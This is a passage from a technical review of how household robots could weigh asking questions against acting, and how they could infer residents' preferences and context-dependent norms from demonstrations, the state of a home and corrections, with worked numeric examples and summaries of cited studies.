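Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The model had to guess an animal out of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases, choose a flight for someone after seeing five of their earlier choices, or shop from a request with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In one example with the same penalty per question in both tasks, the system asked eight questions about the animal and 13 about the patient, and got both right. A system that instead stopped at 90% confidence asked 17 questions about the animal but only nine about the patient, and got the diagnosis wrong.

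Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The following scores are for Gemini on the animal and disease tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
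| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The best alternative changes with the penalty for each question, so a designer who tuned one in advance would often have picked the wrong one. The value-of-information method needs no such tuning, but it did worse at the two highest penalties. With accurate probabilities, it shouldn't do worse on average than staying silent, because it can always choose to stay silent. The −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The experiments subtracted a fixed penalty for each question and didn't measure whether anybody found the questions annoying.

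*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method in a text-based simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were simulated too, so these results don't show how real residents would respond.

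### Where the utilities come from

Few residents would want to give a robot numbers for b, h and c for every chore. They could instead say what they would pay to avoid a disturbance, as the office workers in Horvitz and Apacible's study did, or the robot could start with defaults and adjust them. Rough numbers are often good enough. With c = 2 and an estimated harm of 30 from the dishwasher, the highest p at which the robot should ask is 0.93. If the harm is actually 15 or 60, that limit becomes 0.87 or 0.97, so at p = 0.8 the robot should ask in all three cases. The numbers matter more when c is too high for asking to be worthwhile. At c = 9 and p = 0.8, the robot should act if the harm is 30 but do nothing if it is 60.

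A robot's second question within a minute is also more annoying than its first. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) has a penalty for interrupting that is highest just after it asks something and then falls steadily to a minimum.

Harm is easy to underestimate because one mistake can lead to others. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, simulated household robots that moved objects without being told to. One earlier method had done well on recorded data, where nobody reacted to the robot. When a simulated resident could undo the robot's actions, there was so much to undo that the robot added a net 160% to the resident's usual number of actions. Patel and Chernova weighted nearly all actions equally and left a fuller weighting to future work. If the robot puts a bowl in the wrong place, h should include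 the time spent looking for it and any mistakes the robot makes because the bowl has moved.

The value of an answer is also easy to underestimate because the answer may apply to later tasks. At p = 0.8, an answer about the dishwasher is worth 6 tonight. If it also settles what to do on the next ten similar evenings, it could be worth about 66, and even a question with a penalty of 9 would be worth asking. The methods of Dong's and Nguyen-Hien's teams count only the benefit to the current task. This is a serious omission for a household robot, because people will put up with an occasional question if it prevents many later ones. But the robot has to remember the answer and recognise which evenings are similar.

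### Harm that can't be undone

The harm of a wrong action depends on how easily people can reverse it. Suppose a resident can stop the dishwasher by tapping a phone, which reduces h from 30 to 4. With c = 2, the robot should now act whenever p is above 0.5 instead of 0.93. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found this pattern in a question-answering test. When users could correct a wrong answer, their method asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, whereas the other methods needed more. But correcting the robot also interrupts a person on a call, who has to notice the noise and reach for the phone.

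Suppose instead the robot is deciding whether to throw away a piece of paper that might be the only copy of a prescription. If h is 3,000 and c is 2, it should act without asking only when p is above 0.9993. A robot is unlikely to be able to estimate its own error rate that precisely.

Asking may also be unsafe, because people mishear questions and robots misunderstand answers. If the robot gets the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth p(1 − e)b − (1 − p)eh − c. At p = 0.8 and e = 0.05, this is 5.3 for the dishwasher but −24.4 for the prescription, so the robot should leave the prescription where it is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes unreliable answers in a similar calculation for a robot whose attempt at a task has failed. Its simulated helper was right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

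Expected utility also allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any finite harm. Designers can prevent this by ruling out serious irreversible harms with safety limits that apply regardless of the calculation. They can't just tell the robot to do nothing when in doubt, because doing nothing can also cause harm. If a bath is about to overflow, doing nothing might have a utility of −100 when help is wanted. With b = 10 and h = 30, B is then 110, and the threshold for acting falls from 0.75 to about 0.21.

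### When the robot is too confident

All of these thresholds depend on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the robot estimates p at 0.95 when it is really 0.70, and the penalty for asking a question is 2. The robot starts the dishwasher because it calculates an expected value of 8, but the true expected value is −2. Asking would have been worth 5, so the robot loses 7 by being overconfident. In the opposite case, where p is really 0.95 and the robot estimates 0.70, it asks an unnecessary question and loses only 0.5.

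Language models often make the more harmful mistake, overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents. One model reviewed finished work and gave it a 77% chance of being correct on average, but only 22% of it was. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found systematic overconfidence, although the models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Neither study tested social judgement at home, but a robot that uses a language model to estimate p could have the same problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for passing work to a stronger model and proves a bound that ties the method's success to calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right.

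Designers can correct a model's overconfidence by rescaling its confidence estimates to match past outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues report that this reduced one coding model's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the model had given nearly the same estimates to correct and incorrect work, so rescaling could make its average confidence accurate without helping it distinguish the two.

Designers can also take the decision away from the model. Pathak and Krishna found that the stated confidence of six vision-language models did not indicate whether they were right, and recommended basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models that could answer a question or consult a stronger model. Scores rose by 0.18 to 0.27 points per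 question, with 1 point for a correct answer, when a rule outside the model chose the option with the higher expected score. The rule worked about as well with a single accuracy figure for each model as with the model's confidence in each answer. A robot's planner could therefore describe the scene while ordinary code compares acting, asking and waiting.

That code would still need a measured p for this household, and measuring it by trial takes a long time. If running the dishwasher during calls were welcome only 93% of the time, a robot that did so on 40 evenings would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no unwelcome starts. The robot would also have to treat silence as approval, and each failed trial would disturb a call. Watching when the residents run the machine themselves would disturb them much less.

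## What can a robot infer from the state of a home and from what people do?

A robot that watches residents run the dishwasher can see when they start it, but not why they chose that moment. The usual method for inferring the reason is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the behaviour and searches for reward functions that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the best behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on the inverse method in 2000.

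The method has to assume something about how people's wishes lead to their actions. If a robot assumed that people always do what is best for them, one careless evening could rule out the right explanation. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If a person chooses option c from a set of options C, and r(c) is the reward of c, the usual formula is

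P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. Researchers call a person who fits this formula Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose a resident fills the dishwasher during a partner's video call but doesn't start it until the call ends. At first, the robot thinks it equally likely that the household wants quiet during calls and that nobody minds the noise. Waiting is worth 2 points more than starting at once if the household wants quiet, and 2 points less if nobody minds. With β = 1, the chance of waiting is 0.88 if the household wants quiet and 0.12 if it doesn't, so the robot's belief in the norm rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the resident waits again on a second evening, it rises to 0.98.

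These results depend heavily on β. If the residents are more haphazard and the right value is 0.25, the same two evenings should raise the belief only to 0.73. A robot that wrongly assumed β = 1 would then be overconfident and might start the machine, or hold it back, when it ought to ask. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies such errors, on the grounds that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

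Inferring a reward takes more work than copying what people do, but it can cover more situations. A robot that only copied the resident would delay the dishwasher but might still vacuum outside the door during the call. If it had instead learned a penalty for noise during calls, it would run neither appliance during the call, provided its designers had included noise among the things it can reward or penalize.

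### One rule for many kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want in many ways besides doing chores in front of a robot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly all of these as choices that follow the formula above. To learn from a piece of behaviour, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done. Because the reward function scores only the robot's behaviour, the robot also needs what the paper calls a grounding function, which translates each of the person's options into something the robot itself might do.

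| What a person does | What else they could have done | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the robot how to carry a tray | Carry it in any other way | This way is probably better than most others |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it differently | A path that bends smoothly through the new position is better |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping there is better than finishing |
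| Says "avoid the rug" | Give any other instruction | Routes that stay off the rug are better |
| Leaves a carpet untouched | Leave the home in any other state | Routes that avoid the carpet are better |

A robot can infer norms from the state of a home even when nobody is trying to communicate them. Suppose people can cross a room on a paved path or on a carpet, and the carpet shows no wear. People must have been walking around it, so the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone take the longer route. Jeon and colleagues also mention shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody must have taken the trouble to arrange.

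A robot can combine these kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each one is independent of the others once the reward is known. A tidy shelf and a push on the robot's arm can then both change its belief about the reward. The researchers also used the model to choose which kind of feedback to request. In their test environments, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and asking people to compare two options became more useful later.

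A robot can learn even from the kind of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches it off instead of correcting it with a word, it was probably doing something worse than making a small mistake.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to specify the options. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can't observe what else a person might have done, and that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Working out how far a correction extends to other situations is a separate problem.

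### What an unbroken vase shows

The carpet example draws on an idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019). By the time a robot arrives, people have already arranged the home to suit themselves, so its state reflects much of what they want. This could help the robot infer prohibitions that nobody thinks to mention.

Suppose a vase stands in a busy hallway, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the residents care about it. If they care, the vase had a 0.98 chance of surviving the past year. If they don't, people would have hurried past without looking, and its chance was only 0.30. The vase is intact, so the robot's new belief is

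(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.49 / 0.64 ≈ 0.77

If the robot knew that the vase had survived two such years, its belief would be 0.91. But a vase in a corner of a guest room where nobody walks would probably survive whether or not anyone cared. If its chance of surviving is 0.99 when people care and 0.98 when they don't, the belief stays at about 0.50, because an intact vase is evidence only if people had a chance to break it.

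The algorithm that Shah and colleagues developed applies this reasoning to everything in a simulated room at once. It starts with a candidate reward function, which gives a weight to each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It then works out how a Boltzmann-rational person with that reward would act in every possible situation. Next, it considers every sequence of events over the past T steps that could have led to the state the robot sees now. If s₀ is that state and θ stands for the weights, then

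p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

where the sum covers all possible pasts. The algorithm adjusts θ to make the observed state as probable as it can. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the reward for the task that the robot has been told to do, and the robot plans for the total.

The researchers tested this in small grid worlds where a simulated person, Alice, had been moving around before the robot arrived. They compared their robot with three others. One only followed its instructions. Another also had a penalty for any change to the features of the room. The last had a penalty for "relative reachability", which took away points for actions that made some states of the room harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

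| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase on the way | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Reach a door without breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when told to | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
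| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when not told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the train to keep it in one place. The robot that inferred Alice's wishes had no reason to do this, since the train's position didn't help explain the state of the room. In the apple test, it saw two apples in a basket and concluded that Alice wanted more of them there. Penalties for change couldn't lead a robot to add apples, because they only discourage it from changing things.

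In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. The second inference did no harm in the test. In a home, though, an empty fruit bowl could mean that the residents love fruit or that they wanted to get rid of it, and a robot that does the shopping would need to distinguish these cases.

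The method failed in the last test, where the robot knew Alice's starting point and her shortest route went nowhere near the vase. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, so the robot walked over the vase to reach its own goal. When the algorithm instead assumed that Alice could have started anywhere in the room, the robot avoided the vase. Some of her possible routes now passed the vase, so the fact that it was intact counted as evidence again.

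The same thing happens in the hallway example. If the robot thinks there's an even chance that people regularly pass the vase, the vase's chance of surviving becomes about 0.985 if they care about it and 0.64 if they don't, and the robot's belief that they care rises to 0.61. The failure also came from using a single best estimate of the reward. A robot that kept its belief at 0.5 and compared expected utilities would take a short detour, because a few extra steps are much less bad than a 50% chance of breaking something people value.

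The algorithm also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. It learned little when the assumed time was too short. When the assumed time was too long, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. A household robot could therefore use the state of a home more to learn what it shouldn't disturb than to find new chores. Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should take on inferred tasks, since it might do those instead of what it was asked to do.

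Real homes have far too many possible pasts to list. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state and so sample likely pasts. They tested the method on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". Given ten snapshots of the cheetah running forward, it scored about half as high as a system trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for resembling the snapshots, did almost as well at running forward and much better at running backward. But only the method that simulated the past learned to copy a cheetah balancing on one leg. The researchers found the models that simulate the past hard to train, and the cheetah's world is far simpler than a kitchen.

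A robot can also infer very little about noise or timing from a snapshot of a home. A dishwasher leaves the same clean plates whether it ran during a call or after it. The state of a home is most informative about where things belong and what people protect. To learn a norm about calls, the robot has to observe events or have records of them, such as the dishwasher's log and the residents' calendar. A single reward function for the whole past also can't represent that people behave differently when a guest is present, unless a guest's presence is one of its features.

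### Learning from a few examples

Language models reduce the evidence a robot needs, because they already contain a lot of general knowledge about homes. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) tested in *Housekeep* whether this knowledge was enough for tidying. They asked 372 people where objects belong in each kind of room and where they end up when the home is untidy. The data covered 1,799 objects in 268 categories. A simulated robot then had to find three to five misplaced objects in an unfamiliar house and put them away, without being told which objects were misplaced or where they belonged.

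The robot used RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had trained further on some of the answers. It put 30% of objects in an acceptable place when their categories were in its training data, and 23% when they weren't. It got everything right in only about 1% of attempts. With a complete map of the house, its success rate on the familiar categories rose from 30% to 44%. When it instead had the people's answers but still had to explore, the rate rose to 64%, so not knowing where things belong was the larger problem.

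Even with better general knowledge, a robot couldn't always infer where things belong, because people disagree. In Housekeep, they disagreed most about things like fruit, medicines and packaged food, which some people keep in a cupboard and others on the counter. A robot that learned the most common answer would be wrong in many homes.

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, had the robot learn one person's system from a few examples. The user typed between four and ten placements, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarised them as a rule, in this case that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then applied the rule to new objects. The researchers tested several methods on objects that weren't in the examples, in 96 written scenarios:

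| Information given to the language model | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| No examples, only common sense | 45.6% |
| Examples | 78.5% |
| Examples, which it summarised as a rule first | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

The scenarios had three or four possible places on average, so guessing would have been right roughly 30% of the time. Common sense did better, but a few examples helped far more. A real robot using the method put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The language model always chose the right place for the objects the camera had found, so the errors came from failing to locate, recognise or handle objects.

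TidyBot's users had to type their examples, which is still instruction. A robot that learns by watching has to work out which parts of someone's behaviour matter. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that modelled a user's preferences by watching them do their part of a shared task, such as making pizza. According to *EgoAsk* (2026), other methods combine past arrangements of a person's belongings with the current one.

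*Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), is the largest of these tests, and a 2026 version updated it with newer models. It covers 290 preferences in simulated homes: 75 about how to do something, such as how full to pour a glass, 135 about how to handle or store kinds of objects, and 80 about the order of tasks. In each of 5,000 test cases, the model gets three unexplained demonstrations by the same user, then a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple". It has to plan the steps as that user would want. Because the demonstrations contain several regularities, the model must work out which one applies.

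The researchers measured planning error by counting how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Their main experiments covered storage and order. The correct plans had about 16 steps on average for storage preferences and 36 for preferences about order. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| How the model got the preference | Storage and handling | Order of tasks | Average |
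|---|---|---|---|
| From the demonstrations, planning directly | 6.1 | 21.9 | 14.0 |
| From the demonstrations, stating the preference before planning | 2.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| From the researchers | 0.1 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

Stating the preference first removed nearly half of the average error. When GPT-5.5 knew the preference, it made almost no storage errors, so its storage mistakes came from failing to identify or use what the user wanted. Planning the order of several tasks remained difficult even when the preference was known.

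Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring preferences rather than planning. The comparison may exaggerate this a little, because the prompt that asked for a plan directly never mentioned that the user had preferences. Models did much better when told to infer the preference silently, and better still when they wrote it down. A designer could easily make both changes, and a resident can read and correct a written preference.

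The demonstrations helped GPT-5.5 identify preferences about the order of tasks much more than preferences about storage. It identified 78% of task-order preferences with demonstrations and 19% without them. For storage preferences, the figures were 92% and 82%, which suggests that many of these were easy to guess. Situational norms at home are often about order and timing, so a robot would have to learn many of them by watching.

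GPT-5.5 also had the advantage of written logs of what the user did and accurate descriptions of the scene, which a household robot would lack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from video, identified 58% of the preferences, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5. For the order of tasks, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68% when the test took place in the same room as the demonstrations to 52% when it took place elsewhere, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87% to 78%. When the demonstrations showed a user washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the brief washing step.

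The demonstrations were also unrealistic. A program generated them and followed the chosen preference every time, whereas real residents get tired or distracted and sometimes act against their own rules. The researchers also selected the relevant demonstrations for each test, but a robot would have to find them among weeks of memories.

### What behaviour can't show

A robot can easily mistake a constraint for a choice. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot can infer very little from the mess about how clean he wants the room to be. In the dishwasher example, if the resident waited because the detergent had run out, waiting was the only option. Its probability was 1 whether or not the household wanted quiet, so the robot's belief that the household wanted quiet should have stayed at 0.5. A robot that didn't know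 about the detergent would wrongly raise that belief to 0.88.

This is a serious problem for household robots in particular, because people buy them for chores they don't have the time or strength to do. The state of the home is therefore least reliable as a guide to those chores. A robot that took a pile of laundry on a chair as evidence of where laundry belongs would leave it there.

Residents also constrain one another. One person may keep the kitchen clear only because someone else complains about clutter. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm assumes that one person produced the state of the environment, and they expect homes with several people to need new methods.

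A robot can mistake a habit for a strong preference. Someone may drop their keys on the fridge every evening and spend every morning looking for them. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning would infer a high reward for keys on the fridge. It would also become far too confident, because the method treats each evening as a separate decision. With the numbers from the dishwasher example, ten evenings of waiting would make the odds in favour of the norm nearly 500 million to one. But if the resident settled into a routine years ago and hasn't thought about it since, ten evenings provide little more evidence than one. The robot could learn more when the routine is interrupted, for example by seeing whether the resident moves the keys back after somebody puts them on a hook.

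People can also act on mistaken beliefs. A resident might choose a particular dishwasher programme at night because they think it's the quietest, when it's the loudest. A robot that assumed they knew how loud it was would conclude that they don't mind noise. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method that learns how a person thinks a system works, then uses this to interpret their actions. In simulations, it accurately inferred the goals behind misguided behaviour.

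People sometimes know what they want but do something else. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions people who smoke every day while wishing they could quit. The paper models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

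In one of their examples, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, the person took a long route that avoided a donut shop. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café trip as a random mistake. The researchers' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in when the donuts are close. When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café, even though the person had eaten at the donut shop more often. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this doesn't establish that most people would agree.

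A robot could make the same mistake with a resident who leaves dirty dishes in the sink overnight five times a week and regrets it every morning. If it only counted how often this happened, it would learn that dirty dishes belong in the sink. The model of Evans and colleagues could reach a better answer, but only because they had specified in advance what temptation looks like.

Robots can't learn such assumptions just by watching for longer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns a person's wishes into actions. It proves that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Suppose a resident always waits for calls to end. They may want quiet and be good at getting it, or they may want noise and do the opposite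 of what would achieve it. They may also want nothing and wait automatically. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can distinguish them.

Researchers often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Designers have to supply some assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes. Learning from behaviour is still worth pursuing, since people judge one another's wishes every day and often agree. But the designers' assumptions determine what the robot will conclude about the resident who leaves the dishes, and a resident might reasonably want to know those assumptions.

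A robot might correctly infer what every resident wants and still not know whether they share a norm. Under the definition by Malle and colleagues, people must also demand the behaviour of one another. If two residents always run the dishwasher after calls, they may expect it of each other, or they may both just like doing chores late. One reaction to somebody breaking the pattern could be better evidence of a norm than a month in which everyone waited. For example, a resident who starts the dishwasher during a call may rush back to stop it, apologise, or get an angry look from the person on the call.

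## How can a robot learn where a norm applies and where it stops?

Suppose the robot starts the dishwasher at 9.40 p.m. and the resident interrupts a video call to say "not now". The robot knows that the resident didn't want the dishwasher started then, but it doesn't know why. The resident could mean not during calls, not this late, not that machine, or not while this particular person is on the line. All of these fit what happened, but they call for different behavior tomorrow. The resident will have to repeat the correction if the robot interprets it too narrowly, and the robot will leave dishes dirty when it could have washed them if it interprets the correction too broadly.

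A situational norm depends on its context, so a robot has to learn the context as well as the action. Context matters less for preferences. Someone who likes the mugs on the left-hand shelf probably likes them there at any hour.

### Keeping track of the evidence in each context

A robot can learn a separate norm for each context and record how much evidence it has for each. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, does this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted.

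Suppose a robot is learning whether people here may run the dishwasher after ten. It assigns a weight of 0.5 to "allowed" and 0.2 to "forbidden", and leaves the other 0.3 uncommitted because on some evenings it couldn't tell who was at home. Its belief in "allowed" is 0.5, the weight that directly supports it, and the plausibility of "allowed" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the weight that doesn't contradict it. Together they form the interval [0.5, 0.8]. A robot that has seen nothing has the interval [0, 1], while one that has seen hundreds of evenings split evenly between "allowed" and "forbidden" has something close to [0.5, 0.5]. An ordinary probability might be 0.5 in both cases, which wouldn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

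Each observation moves both ends of the interval:

new belief = p₁ · old belief + p₂ · belief given the observation

Plausibility follows the same rule, and p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. With p₁ = 0.8 and a starting interval of [0, 1], the interval becomes [0.20, 1] if one resident runs the machine after ten. If a second resident then refuses to, it becomes [0.16, 0.80], and if a third runs the machine, it becomes [0.33, 0.84]. Each observation narrows the interval by a fifth, whatever the person does, and disagreement keeps it near the middle. The method can give some people more weight, so a parent's behaviour could count for more than a toddler's.

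Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated learners that moved from a library into a boardroom. The learners received survey answers rather than observations of real behaviour. The survey showed 360 people pictures of such places and asked what they considered permitted there. One learner always had its correct location, while the other was uncertain of its location near the doorway and counted what it observed there towards both places.

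| Action | Share of people who said it was allowed | Learner that knew where it was | Learner that was unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
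| Drinking in the library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

The first learner's intervals all contain the true share. The second learner's intervals are narrower, because it used the doorway observations twice, and the true share lies outside all of them. It also produced an estimate for drinking in the library, on which it had no data. A household robot that can't tell a meeting from a television behind a closed door would likewise end up both wrong and more confident than a robot that can.

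The method also needs a list of contexts to start with, and it doesn't apply anything it learns about the library to a bookshop.

### Recognising the context

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a robot learn the contexts as well. An experimenter steered Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each one, Pepper turned its head from side to side for 20 seconds. It used an existing image-recognition network to turn the pictures into lists of numbers and compared these with the averages it had stored for earlier scenes. If nothing was close enough, it treated the place as new and asked for its name. Pepper was right about four of the five places that were new to it and four of the five that belonged to a kind it had already seen.

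Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions were allowed there. The actions included talking quietly, walking around and watching through its camera, which was not allowed in the bathroom. After a single answer, Pepper set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0]. This represents complete certainty, which loses much of the advantage of intervals.

Pepper could ask at most 30 questions. It learned norms for 24 pairs of room type and action, and six of those reflected conflicting answers. Each conflict took at least two questions, so Pepper must have used all 30, and the answer must have changed every time it repeated a question in a second room of the same type. For example, it was not allowed to talk quietly in the first library but was in the second. The experimenter typed the answers, so they aren't evidence about real libraries. But they illustrate that "library"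 can be too coarse a context, and "living room" surely is too coarse, since people use the same sofa for parties and for naps.

A crowd in a living room may be a party, where a robot could offer drinks, while a crowd in an office may be a meeting. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, therefore tried to separate what a robot can learn from the room and what it can learn from the people in it. Their system makes two copies of each picture. One hides the people, pets and robots behind boxes, and the other shows only them. Two neural networks process the copies, and a third part combines the results into a score from 1 to 5 for each of nine robot actions, such as vacuuming or starting a conversation.

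The researchers trained it on computer-generated scenes that people had rated, first in a home and then in five office spaces, one after another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings, compared with 0.53 when it didn't separate the room from the people. Separating them made no clear difference either when the networks could learn from all six places at once (0.57 with separation, 0.58 without). A small store of 60 old examples that the system kept rehearsing helped more. As the system learned new places, its typical error on earlier ones grew by 0.02 points with the store and 0.08 without it. A household robot that has to learn about a new baby without forgetting about calls could use the same method, storing only a few examples.

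### Norms that switch on and off

A robot can also learn when a norm becomes active. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They give each norm its own reward function, and the context determines how much each one counts. If s is the robot's own situation and c the context, the total reward is

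R(s, c) = Σₖ φₖ(s, c) · Rₖ(s)

R₀ is the reward for the chore, each other Rₖ is the reward for a norm, and the weights φₖ are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose starting the dishwasher has a reward of 10 for the chore and −15 under a norm of quiet. During a call, the weights might be 0.3 for the chore and 0.7 for quiet, so the total reward for starting it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−15) = −7.5. When nobody is on a call, the weights might be 0.95 and 0.05, and the total is 8.75. The method learns the rewards and weights together by adjusting both to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

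The alternative is to treat every combination of circumstances as a separate context. Ten guests who may each want a drink or not produce 1,024 contexts, and computing time grows with that number. In Guo's method, the number of reward functions grows only in proportion to the number of guests.

Guo and colleagues tested this in two simulations, with 500 demonstrations for each. In one, a robot waiter on its way to the kitchen had to go to guests who wanted something and keep clear of those who didn't. In the other, a supply car followed a faster marathon runner and had to reach a supply point only when the runner stopped there. With one guest or one supply point, the method and three older ones all learned to help every time, but two of the older methods never learned to leave the runner alone. With five guests or supply points, those two were too slow to be worth running. The third could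 still serve the party but did worse at helping the runner.

These results show that the calculation is feasible, but the designers had already done the part that would be hard in a home. They decided that guests' wishes were the context and gave the robot waiter each guest's wishes as an input. The method also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context, but in a home, a vacuum cleaner can wake the baby and change which norms apply. Few households will demonstrate a chore correctly 500 times to train a robot.

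### Norms that follow the owner

Some norms depend more on who owns an object than on the room or the hour. A robot clearing a table should throw away an empty can but keep a photograph. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns both who owns each object and which norms depend on ownership. It stores norms as readable rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", and separately stores the probability that each person owns each object. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule if its strength exceeds a threshold the user has set.

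The system learns where a rule applies from examples. When someone forbids an action on one object, the system starts with the broadest rule, "never do this", and adds conditions until the rule covers few objects on which the action is allowed. When someone permits an action that an existing rule forbids, the system adds an exception to that rule.

The system treats spoken rules differently. Tan and colleagues note that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it", because people leave out what the situation makes obvious. But the speaker almost never means that nobody's stuff may be touched. So the system can narrow a spoken rule to fit its examples, but it doesn't widen the rule. This suggests that a robot told "no dishwasher during calls" should look for exceptions before it extends the rule to other machines.

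A correction can also change what the robot believes about ownership. If it already knows not to throw away owned things, and somebody stops it from throwing away a cup, the cup is probably owned, but there may instead be some other rule about cups. Ideally the robot would weigh both explanations at once. Tan and colleagues had no good starting probabilities for rules, so as a shortcut, their system looks for new rules only if the existing ones contradict more than 10% of what people have told it.

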